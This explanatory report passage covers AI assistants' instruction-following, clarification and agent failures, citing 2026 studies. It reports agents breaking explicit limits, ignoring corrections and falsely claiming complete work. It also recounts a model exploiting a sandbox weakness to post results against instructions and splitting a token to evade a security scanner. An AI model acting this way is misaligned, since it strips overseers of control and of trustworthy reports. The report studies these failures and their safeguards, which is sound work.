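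These figures need some caution. On IFEval, GPT-4o's average for the worst-met requirement was 80.3%, higher than its requirement-level rate of 78.9%. That is impossible if each requirement is either met or not met, as it should be when a program checks it. Either the researchers gave partial credit somewhere or the scores contain a mistake. Zhao and colleagues also tested only older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

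If the improvement is real, the model probably understood each requirement but lacked a strategy for meeting both. The extra instructions give it a way to combine the word limit with another requirement, but they don't explain what "under 200 words" means.

### Slips, refusals and misunderstandings

A model that fails a task may have ignored the instruction or made one small mistake in following it. In one conversation from *COMPLEXIF*, the user wanted a poem in which the last word of each sentence became the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right, but ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". It had plainly understood the rule, but the program gave the poem the same score it would have given one that ignored the rule completely.

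In another conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a social media adviser whose knowledge of trends ended in early 2023. Under the rules, it had to admit this if asked about later trends. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini offered "the absolute latest playbook". It still followed other parts of the role, keeping the required tone and including an emoji. This looks more like a lapse of understanding than the poem does, because Gemini seems not to have realized that a question about June 2024 called for the admission. But it may have realized this and failed to act on it, and one answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

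Vasileva's breakdown of the letter-avoidance tasks is more systematic. GPT-5.2 failed to avoid a forbidden letter 493 times. In 443 of those cases (90%), it refused the task as impossible and used the letter in its explanation. The other 50 were real attempts that broke the rule. GPT-5.4 Pro was similar, with 397 refusals in 431 failures. Llama 3.1 405B failed 511 times and never refused.

| Type of failure, all 15 models | Number | Share |
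|---|---|---|
| Used the letter in a real attempt | 4,022 | 76% |
| Said that the task could not be done | 989 | 19% |
| Used the letter while restating the rule | 210 | 4% |
| Confused capital and small letters | 46 | 1% |

A model that replies that it can't avoid the letter has registered the ban. If the task was possible, the model was wrong about its own abilities, much like the woman in Pettit's example who understands "juice" but doesn't bring any. Some of the refusals may have been right, because Vasileva's software removed only the contradictions it recognised, and she didn't require, as Xu and colleagues did, that at least one model had completed each task. GPT-5.2's low score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that it misunderstands what it means to avoid a letter.

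The real attempts are harder to interpret. In 71% of them, the forbidden letter first appeared in the first fifth of the answer, which doesn't fit the idea that models obey at first and gradually forget. The models may never have registered the ban, or they may have opened with a habitual phrase before the ban had any effect.

Vasileva takes near misses as a sign of comprehension. A 48-word text with a 50-word target fails but gets a partial score of 0.96. This is reasonable for a word count, because a model that ignored the target would rarely come so close. For other requirements, a model can get a high partial score even if it ignores the requirement. Most words in a short text appear only once anyway, and models averaged a partial score of 79% on a rule against repeating words but fully obeyed it only 28% of the time.

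The same is true of the lawyer's exclusion. A summary containing one price is more than 99% free of prices, whether the assistant missed a single figure or never noticed the instruction. The lawyer would learn more from seeing which price was left in. A late-payment charge buried in a long clause suggests a slip, or a narrow idea of what counts as a price. The monthly fee in the first sentence suggests that the exclusion had no effect.

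## What users leave unsaid, and whether the assistant guesses or asks

An assistant can meet every requirement in the lawyer's message and still not know who should get the summary. The client is a company, and the lawyer has been writing to both its finance director and its operations manager, so "for my client" could mean either. The assistant understands all the words, but they leave out part of what the lawyer wants.

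### Who can fill the gap

Every instruction has gaps, and convention fills most of them. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract doesn't say that it has to be accurate or in the same language as the contract, because people who ask for a summary nearly always want both. An assistant that invents a clause because nobody told it not to doesn't understand the purpose of a summary.

The assistant can fill other gaps from earlier in the conversation. The lawyer doesn't say how much to explain, but two messages earlier they mentioned the company has never signed a supply contract, so the assistant should explain what a notice period is. If it uses the term without explaining it, it has probably overlooked a fact it had.

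Only the lawyer can say which of the two contacts should receive the summary. The assistant couldn't work it out by knowing more about contracts or reading the conversation more carefully. It could choose wording that suits both readers, much as Tim could rely on what every reading of Chet's remark had in common, but it would still have to choose an address before sending the email.

What an assistant needs to ask the user depends on what it can look up. If the firm's files show that all legal advice goes to the finance director, an assistant that can read them has no reason to ask who should receive it.

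*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates two problems that often share a name. An ambiguous request has more than one interpretation, as "Leave out the prices" does. The paper reserves "underspecified" for a request that is clear about the problem but omits a fact needed to solve it. Suppose the lawyer asks for the last day the client can give notice but doesn't mention that the parties signed a week later than the date on the first page. That request has only one meaning, but the assistant can't answer it correctly without the signing date.

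The paper argues that a missing fact is harder to notice than an ambiguity, because the competing readings of an ambiguous request are in its wording, but nothing there shows that a fact is missing. Users also rarely know what the model lacks. The model can assume a likely value without saying so and answer confidently, as an assistant would if it counted from the printed date. But ambiguity can be hard to notice too. Few people would see three readings in "the prices" until they found four different sums in the contract.

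### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, is the largest study of how often gaps cause trouble. It analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude, which Anthropic drew at random from Claude website traffic between April 25 and May 9, 2026.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers never read these conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool that has a language model answer set questions about each conversation and then groups similar ones. The Stanford team wrote the questions and received the totals, along with a description of each group. They asked whether each conversation contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards their goal. If it did, the model also recorded where the friction came from, whether it led to anything useful and what the user did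 next.

Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. The table shows where it came from.

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| The user left something out and the model misinterpreted the request | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly because it lacked an ability or made something up | 38.6% |
| The user alone, by leaving something out | 18.8% |
| The user alone, through hostile aims | 0.6% |

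Something the user left out therefore played a part in 60.8% of the conversations with friction, or about 30% of all conversations. Attributing friction to the user or the model is partly a matter of judgment, though. If the lawyer doesn't name a recipient and the assistant picks the wrong one, the lawyer could have been clearer, but the assistant could also have asked.

The overall rate doesn't measure how often assistants fail, because Shao and colleagues count rounds of clarification as friction. An assistant that asks a useful question could therefore raise the rate. A wrong guess that the user never notices could lower it, since the conversation may contain nothing for the model to find.

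The labels are also only lightly tested. For each question, the team compared a model's answers with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the prompts until they matched 100% of the time. Because the team fitted the prompts to these conversations, the final score doesn't show how accurate the labels are on others.

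Users leave a lot out even when the stakes are high. The study scored how precisely people worded their requests, from 1 for a vague goal up to a maximum that the paper gives as both 5 and 6. The average score was 2.74 and the most common was 2. Requests about high-stakes tasks scored only 21% higher than requests about trivial ones, although the conversations were nearly twice as long (12.4 turns versus 6.5). Legal and financial guidance had the highest stakes of the nine subject areas, and about 24% of its conversations involved work where a mistake could have severe consequences.

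When friction arose, users actively tried to deal with it in 78.7% of cases. In about half, they repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing material, and in 22.3% they restated the request.

Direct repairs led to a productive outcome (clarification, refinement or learning) 61.8% of the time. Attempts to find out whether there was a misunderstanding, such as asking a clarifying question, did so 67.1% of the time. The most successful specific moves were challenging the model's reasoning (81.5%), asking for a simpler output (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Restating the request ended unproductively more often than other responses did. This happened in 19.8% of cases when users only changed the wording, and in 40.4% when they restated a request after removing an image.

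This pattern makes sense if the original request left out information, because rewording it doesn't necessarily add what was missing. The lawyer who writes "Please make it clearer" is only repeating the request, but adding "they've never signed a supply contract" would let the assistant know what to explain. However, users chose their own repairs, and some may have reworded a request because the model couldn't do the task at all, in which case any other repair might have failed too. The study also covers only chat, so it doesn't show what happens when an assistant fills a gap by acting.

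### Whether assistants notice the gap

Experiments can test what the Stanford data can't, because researchers who remove information from a request know exactly what is missing.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources over many steps and write a long answer. The researchers gave them underspecified queries without warning them that anything might be missing, and sorted their responses into three types. For example, the lawyer might ask such an agent whether the contract's notice period is unusually long, without saying which country's law applies.

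| Type of response | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Unaware | Compare the notice period with English contracts, without comment |
| Assume | Write "I assume that English law applies" and continue |
| Ask | Stop and ask which country's law applies |

Every agent most often continued without mentioning the gap in the user's instruction. When agents acknowledged a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. GPT-5.4 with tools and DR Tulu-8B, a small open model, stated assumptions more often than the others, while Tongyi-DR acknowledged gaps least often.

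The paper suggests that the gaps the agents passed over may have been mild enough for them to infer a plausible interpretation. That is probably true of some gaps, but leaving out details lowered the quality of answers to a large share of the queries, so mild gaps are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

"Unaware" may also be the wrong word for some of these responses, because an agent that doesn't mention a gap might still have noticed it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. If so, training models to mention the gaps they notice would help more than training them to notice gaps.

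In programming, *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested separately whether AI agents could detect that a task was underspecified, ask targeted questions, and use the answers. It used an underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of problems from real software projects. The agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. But when they interacted with the user about an incomplete task, they obtained vital information, and their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working alone.

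If that figure is relative, as the wording suggests, an agent that solved 20 of 100 tasks alone would solve about 35 with the user's help. That was the best case, and the study is from early 2025, but it still suggests that agents were better at using a conversation than at recognizing when they needed one. An agent that always asked would get the benefit but would also bother users whose instructions were complete.

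A wrong guess in a small programming task usually does limited damage. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that most coding studies of clarification use single functions or repairs to an existing program. It has agents build whole projects from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect the overall design and how the program connects to others. By the time someone discovers the wrong guess, much of the work may depend on it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* makes a similar point about conversations, where an early assumption shapes every later turn and may become apparent only in the final answer, if at all.

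Higher success rates don't settle how often an assistant should ask questions. In one of the coding studies that *ICAE-Bench* describes, models get the missing information from a simulated user. Unlike the lawyer, a simulated user can answer any number of questions without losing a working day.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking is worthwhile if it saves the user more than it costs them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a long line of research that values a question by the improvement its answer makes possible. In the simplest case, the user's answer fills the gap completely, and the assistant should ask if

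*p* × *C* > *Q*

Here *p* is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *C* is how bad a wrong guess would be, and *Q* is how bad it would be to interrupt the user.

Suppose the assistant thinks the summary is for the finance director and has a 10% chance of being wrong. Stopping to answer a question takes the lawyer two minutes. If the assistant drafts the summary for the wrong person, adjusting it takes five minutes. If it sends legal advice to the wrong person, the lawyer might spend five hours explaining and apologising. The numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic.

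| | Drafting for the finance director | Sending to the finance director |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 5 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Average cost of guessing | 0.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost of asking | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Better choice | Guess | Ask |

The assistant should draft without asking but ask before it sends the email, even though the same information is missing and it is equally sure of its guess in both cases. A question is worth asking when the chance of error is greater than *Q* divided by *C*. That threshold is 2/5, or 40%, for the draft and 2/300, or about 0.7%, for the email, so the assistant should ask before sending unless it is more than 99.3% sure.

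An overconfident assistant therefore does the most harm where mistakes are serious. Suppose it puts the chance of error at 0.5% when it is really 10%. It still rightly drafts without asking. But it now estimates that sending the email without asking would lose 0.005 × 300 = 1.5 minutes on average, which is less than the two minutes a question takes, so it sends the email. An assistant that doesn't notice the gap behaves as if *p* were zero, so it would never ask, however serious the error might be.

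How much a question burdens the user depends on when and how the assistant asks it. The lawyer has to check the email before it is sent anyway, so a line at the top of the draft asking "Should this go to the finance director?" adds only a few seconds.

Combining questions can also make them worth asking when a single question wouldn't be. Suppose the assistant has three gaps to fill before it drafts, each with a 30% chance of a wrong guess that would take five minutes to correct. Correcting wrong guesses would then take an average of 1.5 minutes per gap. If an interruption takes a minute and a half of the lawyer's time, plus half a minute for each question, asking one question takes two minutes, which is more than the 1.5 it saves on average. Asking all three in one message takes three minutes and saves an average of 4.5.

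*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* notes that some answers are valuable because they make a useful next question possible. For example, the assistant might ask who will read the summary and learn that the finance director will forward it to the board. That answer may not change the draft, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask whether the board knows about the cancellation penalty. An assistant that valued each question only by what its own answer changed would ask too few questions like the first one.

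### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both admit that the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies to the models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) applies to Claude. The OpenAI rules described below come from the October 2025 edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly its guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of what its models can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on unclear requests, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe.

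Neither company wants its models to rely only on the literal wording of a request. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret what people ask for "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word may be too literal an answer. Someone who asks for help making an essay flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

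OpenAI tells its models to consider the intention and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. If a user pastes only an error message, the model should assume they want an explanation. However, working out what a user wants doesn't authorise the model to do whatever would achieve it. A model can advise someone about a conflict with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

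Both documents also cover standards that users don't state. Anthropic distinguishes a person's final goals from what it calls background desiderata, preferences so obvious that the person might not mention them even if asked about their goals. A programmer's final goal is usually code that works, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. A background preference would be to keep the code in the same programming language. By the same reasoning, if the lawyer's assistant notices that two clauses give different notice periods, it should tell the lawyer but not rewrite the contract.

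When the context doesn't reveal a user's preference, OpenAI has its models assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This works well when convention fills the gap, but it doesn't help with the choice between the finance director and the operations manager, because the average person has no preference between them.

Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". OpenAI wants its models to avoid trivial questions. If the user's intention is unclear, a model should give an answer that fits several readings or make a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". OpenAI asks for more caution when a model acts for a user whose goals are unclear, and tells it to minimize the expected harm from irreversible mistakes.

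That last rule is close to the calculation above, and it gives the most weight to harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI lists sending emails among the actions with side effects. It also tells models to ask for confirmation before a potentially harmful action if the user may have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not". If the lawyer had typed "do send it until I have checked it", the assistant should have asked about the instruction before sending anything.

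In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to plan and book a business trip to London. The model replies with a list that includes three hotel nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and an assumed preference for non-stop flights, then asks whether to go ahead. This single question covers many small gaps in the request, so the user can correct several guesses in one reply, before the model has spent any money.

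These rules leave the hardest decisions to the model. "Genuine" and "appropriate" don't specify how unsure it has to be, and a rule about unclear requests can't help if the model doesn't detect that a request is unclear. The research agents that silently chose an interpretation may not have detected any ambiguity, in which case such a rule would not have helped.

### Too many questions and too few

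When an assistant asks frequent questions, the user has to do work they wanted to delegate. The lawyer asked for a summary to save time, and answering twenty questions about it could take longer than writing it. The lawyer may also have no answer ready for some questions, having never considered, for example, whether a liability cap is a price. Anthropic warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and treats the risk of too much caution as equal in reality to the risk of harm. In the block-building tests by Bila and colleagues, asking a reliable speaker about gaps it could have filled hurt Gemini's results badly.

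OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions can train users to approve everything. Suppose the assistant asks a lawyer "Send to the finance director?" before sending each of a hundred summaries, ten of which should go to the operations manager. A lawyer who reads every request will catch all ten mistakes. One who habitually clicks "yes" and reads only a tenth of the requests will catch about one, so about nine summaries will go to the wrong person with the lawyer's apparent approval. Trivial questions therefore do harm that is easy to miss when judging each one separately, because they make the user less likely to read the important ones.

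The case against confident guesses is that users often can't see them. A summary that gives the wrong deadline for notice looks like one that gives the right one. The lawyer might spot the mistake because they know when the parties signed, but the client probably wouldn't. In the study by Shao and colleagues, only users who had noticed that something was wrong could use the repairs.

The assistant can avoid much of this trouble by stating its assumptions. "I've counted from March 3, the date on the first page" takes a few seconds to read, and the lawyer can see exactly what to check. This works less well when there are many assumptions, because users would read a list of thirty no more carefully than thirty requests for confirmation. The assistant therefore has to choose the few that would matter most if wrong, which is again a problem of relevance.

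The assistant also has to state an assumption while the user can still correct it. The lawyer can still change the recipient after reading "I've written this for the finance director" at the top of a draft, but not after reading "I've sent this to the finance director."

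## Agents that act on part of an instruction

When an assistant only writes text, the lawyer decides what to do with it. An agent can also use tools, so if it misses a requirement, it may act on that mistake by filing or emailing the document. Suppose the lawyer gives an agent access to the firm's files and email and makes the same request as before.

| Step | What the agent does | What it takes to put right |
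|---|---|---|
| Draft | Leaves in "interest at 1.5% a month on overdue sums" | The lawyer deletes a sentence |
| File | Saves the draft in the client's folder as "Contract summary, final" | The lawyer also has to find and replace the saved copy |
| Send | Resumes work the next day, takes "final" to mean that the lawyer has approved the text, and emails it | Nobody can take the email back |
| Report | Writes, "The summary is finished and filed, with all prices removed" | The lawyer first has to discover that something is wrong |

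The agent sent the email without the required check because of a file name it had chosen itself. It may have understood that it had to wait for the check, but wrongly concluded that the check had been done. Its report makes a false claim about the prices and doesn't mention the email, so the lawyer has no reason to look in the sent folder.

Most of the evidence on these failures concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands in software projects. These agents leave detailed records, so researchers can compare the user's request with the agent's actions and its later account of them.

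### Limits that agents break in real projects

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. They looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that became visible because the developer objected. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

The agent broke an explicit limit in 38.33% of the episodes, or about 6,200 times. That averages three violations for every ten sessions, although some sessions had several. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of the episodes, often because the request left something out. An episode could belong to more than one category.

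Some of these agents also disregarded corrections. Developers told them to mark a task as done only after explicit approval, but the agents kept marking tasks as done without it, even after repeated objections. The lawyer's instruction "don't send it until I have checked it" also requires approval before an action.

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort and lost trust in the agent. In 11 episodes the agent did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those it had done something it was explicitly not authorised to do, such as finalising a release without confirmation. But developers prevented much of the harm themselves. Among problems that were resolved in the log, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99% of cases.

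These figures don't measure how often agents break limits that nobody checks, because an episode counted only if a developer complained. But complaints were common in *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions that supplied part of the data, where users pushed back in 44% of turns. Tang and colleagues also found that the rate of misalignment per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken limits and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. So agents seem to have improved faster at writing code than at keeping to what they were told.

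### Rules in project files

Developers can avoid repeating a rule by writing it in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow these rules. They collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made while those files were in force. A language model then wrote a small program for each rule to check whether a commit obeyed it.

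GitHub's Copilot followed the average rule in 66.0% of the relevant commits, Anthropic's Claude Code in 52.2% and OpenAI's Codex in 51.2%. The agents worked on different projects with different rules, so these figures don't show that Copilot is the best at following rules. Agents followed some rules consistently and others never, partly because about a quarter of the rules had only one relevant commit and could only score 0% or 100%.

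Many rules are also excluded because a commit can't show whether the agent obeyed them. For example, running the linter, a program that looks for likely mistakes, leaves no trace in the finished files. The lawyer's condition on sending has the same problem, because a summary in the client's folder looks the same whether or not anyone checked it before it went out.

Rules that tell an agent to hold back may be the hardest to convey. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with rules about AI contributions. Some rules add a step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code, and agents followed these part of the time. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for example, disclosed its role in 37% of runs. Other rules require the agent to refuse the work or hand it to a person, and no agent ever followed those without help.

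The agents scored zero, but most had probably never read the rules, since they opened the file containing the policy in only 12 of 347 runs. However, hand-offs stayed at zero in every condition, including those designed to steer the agents towards the rules. Some of these zeros come from as few as nine runs, so the true rate could be as high as about a third.

### Following a rule that is out of date

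An agent can also notice a conflict between two sources and still choose the wrong one. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another, as happens when a team changes its convention and forgets to update the file. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each project.

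The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code told the user about the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report any inconsistencies. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

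Claude Code evidently had the information it needed before the change, but it had no reason to rank the code above the file. Xu and Wu suggest that it ranked the file higher because of its training. The software presents a project file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. The experiment's results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test the training itself.

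Claude Code wasn't clearly disobeying anyone either, because the file contained an instruction to use the old convention, and nobody had told it to prefer the code until Xu and Wu added their sentence. The lawyer could cause the same problem with an old note in the client's folder that reads "always include the fee". An agent might mention that the note conflicts with "leave out the prices" and then include the fee anyway.

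### Work reported as finished

The lawyer could catch many of these mistakes if the agent reported them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such reports are in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models long but feasible reviews, such as checking a billing service for security problems. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and the researchers asked each agent in the prompt to describe how it had scoped its review.

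A file counted as covered if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model read each report and judged whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed a complete review. The table gives these results as shares of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
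|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

About four in five incomplete reviews were misleading. An agent might reasonably think a few targeted searches are enough for a review, but that wouldn't excuse claiming to have read files it never opened.

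The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted they hadn't covered every file missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five kinds of review, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from real sessions, compared each with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

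In a separate set of claims that agents retracted when challenged, 69.3% overstated how far the work had succeeded. Many of these agents had done real work. One merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Dealing with a challenged report took a median of three more messages from the user and an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

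An agent can also mislead a user with a report in which every sentence is true. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a Spotify task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all the additions the user wanted, then gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task as complete and mentioned only the additions. The lawyer's agent would mislead in much the same way if it reported filing the summary but didn't mention the email.

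### Why an agent might say it has finished

Some false reports come from a misunderstanding. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a one-page file of rules, two of which turned out to conflict in his tasks. One required agents to add idempotency keys, labels that stop a repeated request from, say, charging a customer twice. The other required them to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify such keys.

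Three agents followed the task and did about as well as without the file. Codex added the keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had written itself passed, so its report was accurate for the task as it had interpreted it. An agent that misunderstands a requirement can therefore report success without hiding anything. All 11 steps came from four projects, and Dhuri ran each combination only once, so Codex might not interpret the rules this way again.

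This explanation doesn't work for agents that claimed to have read files they hadn't opened, because the agents' own records contradicted those claims. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, since someone grading a report often can't see whether the agent did the work. They didn't test this idea, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

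An agent may also stop out of habit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that move around and handle objects. Some of these agents reported success before making any progress. According to the paper, they might have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task. We can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

### Misunderstood, lost or overridden

An agent that breaks a limit may have misunderstood it, lost track of it, or understood it and set it aside to complete the task. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of broken limits to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction. This is weak evidence that agents override limits they understand, because the category collects the cases that no more specific cause explains, and "clearly received" means only that the instruction appears in the conversation. Two human annotators also agreed on the cause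 in just 65% of a sample of episodes.

A case at OpenAI shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company asked an internal model to work on a public benchmark for training small language models and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions say to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results on GitHub.

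OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

The hour of searching shows that the model kept trying to submit the results after running into a barrier, but not that it still remembered the Slack rule. OpenAI also reports that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so the model may have forgotten the rule. It may have taken "only to Slack" to apply to progress updates but not to the benchmark's formal submission. Or it may have recognised that the two instructions conflicted and followed the one that completed the task. OpenAI doesn't say what the model's reasoning included about the Slack rule.

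Researchers could test these explanations by restoring a copy of the session from just before the post and changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the session | The model lost the rule | The model misread the rule | The model overrode the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user said about posting results | It can't say | It repeats the rule but thinks GitHub is allowed | It says GitHub isn't allowed |
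| Repeat the rule in the same words | It stops | It still posts | It may still post |
| Explain that the rule excludes GitHub | It stops | It stops | It may still post |

Asking a model about the rule also reminds it of the rule, so a model that had stopped using the rule might still answer correctly. The best evidence of overriding would therefore be that the model mentioned the rule unprompted before acting, then went ahead anyway. Even then, it might have believed that the benchmark's instructions took priority. Xu and Wu's method would help test this. If adding a sentence that says the user's limits come first stops the post, the model had ranked the two instructions wrongly and wasn't set on submitting regardless of what the user said.

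OpenAI gives stronger evidence of overriding in another case. A model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when the program ran. It said, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get round the scanner, so it must have noticed the barrier. The barrier was a scanner and not a user's instruction, so this doesn't settle what happened with Slack, but it shows that some models knowingly work around a limit to reach a goal.

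Much less is public about a later case. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. All three explanations fit this report, since an agent exceeds its scope whether it forgets the boundary, misjudges it or ignores it. OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol. If both accounts are right, a newer model isn't necessarily better at this than the one before it.

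The remedy depends on why an agent broke a limit. Restating the limit could help an agent that has lost it, and explaining it could help one that has misread it. Neither is likely to stop an agent that understands the limit but puts the task first.

### Restating the limits

Restating a limit is the best supported of the three remedies considered here. In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, repeating a rule right beside the request brought almost full compliance. However, their email agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions after such a reminder. That failure rate would be too high for a lawyer who needs to check advice before an agent emails it.

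Those tests repeated a rule once. An agent that works for hours might need a reminder before every step with consequences, and the effect of repeated reminders is less certain. Dhuri planned to test restating rules at each step but didn't run that part of his study.

A reminder can also specify which instruction takes priority, as Xu and Wu's sentence did. The lawyer might add, "If anything in the files conflicts with this message, follow the message and tell me about the conflict." Xu and Wu's sentence worked in small projects where a file conflicted with the code, but it may be less effective for an agent that has a strong reason to finish the task.

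OpenAI says that training its model to remember instructions over long runs kept it aligned for longer, but it gives no figures.

### Listing the requirements and checking them off

A lawyer might ask the agent to list every requirement and confirm each one before it reports back. This makes the agent consider the exclusion and the condition separately, but the check relies on the agent's own judgment. Codex's tests passed because it had written them to fit its own interpretation. If the lawyer's agent doesn't count interest as a price, it will mark "no prices" as met even though the summary still includes the interest. In Vasileva's experiment, described earlier, self-checking let models handle only one or two more requirements.

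A separate checker that can read the record of the work does better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports and the records behind them, and asked whether each report contained any unfaithful claims. It identified 59.7% of the reports that did. They then built a detector on the same model to look for specific kinds of error, such as crediting a change to the wrong version. The detector identified 87.0%, and about 9% of its alarms were false.

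This suggests that a checklist is useful when each item has to match something in the record. For the lawyer, checking "prices removed" would require a list of every sum in the draft, and checking "not sent" would require looking in the sent folder. However, the same researchers designed the categories and labelled the reports, so the detector might do less well against other people's judgments.

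Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate parts of a review to subagents, which are further copies of a model that each handle one part. Delegation made coverage more complete, but some reviews still had gaps, and the six models failed to disclose them in 83% to 100% of those runs.

### Asking before an irreversible act

The lawyer's instruction requires confirmation before the email goes out, but it relies on the agent to stop. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, no agent ever handed its work to a person when a rule required it. The software around the agent can enforce the pause instead. For example, the email tool could block messages to the client until the lawyer has approved the text.

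Dhuri tested a barrier of this type, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a mock service and used no language model. With the filter in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all 11 of their forbidden requests. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, though the service refused three of them. The two sets of runs used different instruction files, so the comparison is rough. But the filter didn't depend on why an agent had made a request, so it would stop an agent that had forgotten the limit as well as one that was ignoring it.

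OpenAI's model found a hole in its sandbox after an hour. OpenAI has since added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, though it hasn't published the rates. It judged the actions they missed to be of low severity.

The email tool also has to tie the lawyer's approval to a particular version, because a late edit may need a new check. But if every edit cancels the approval, the tool will ask for approval so often that the lawyer may start to give it without reading.
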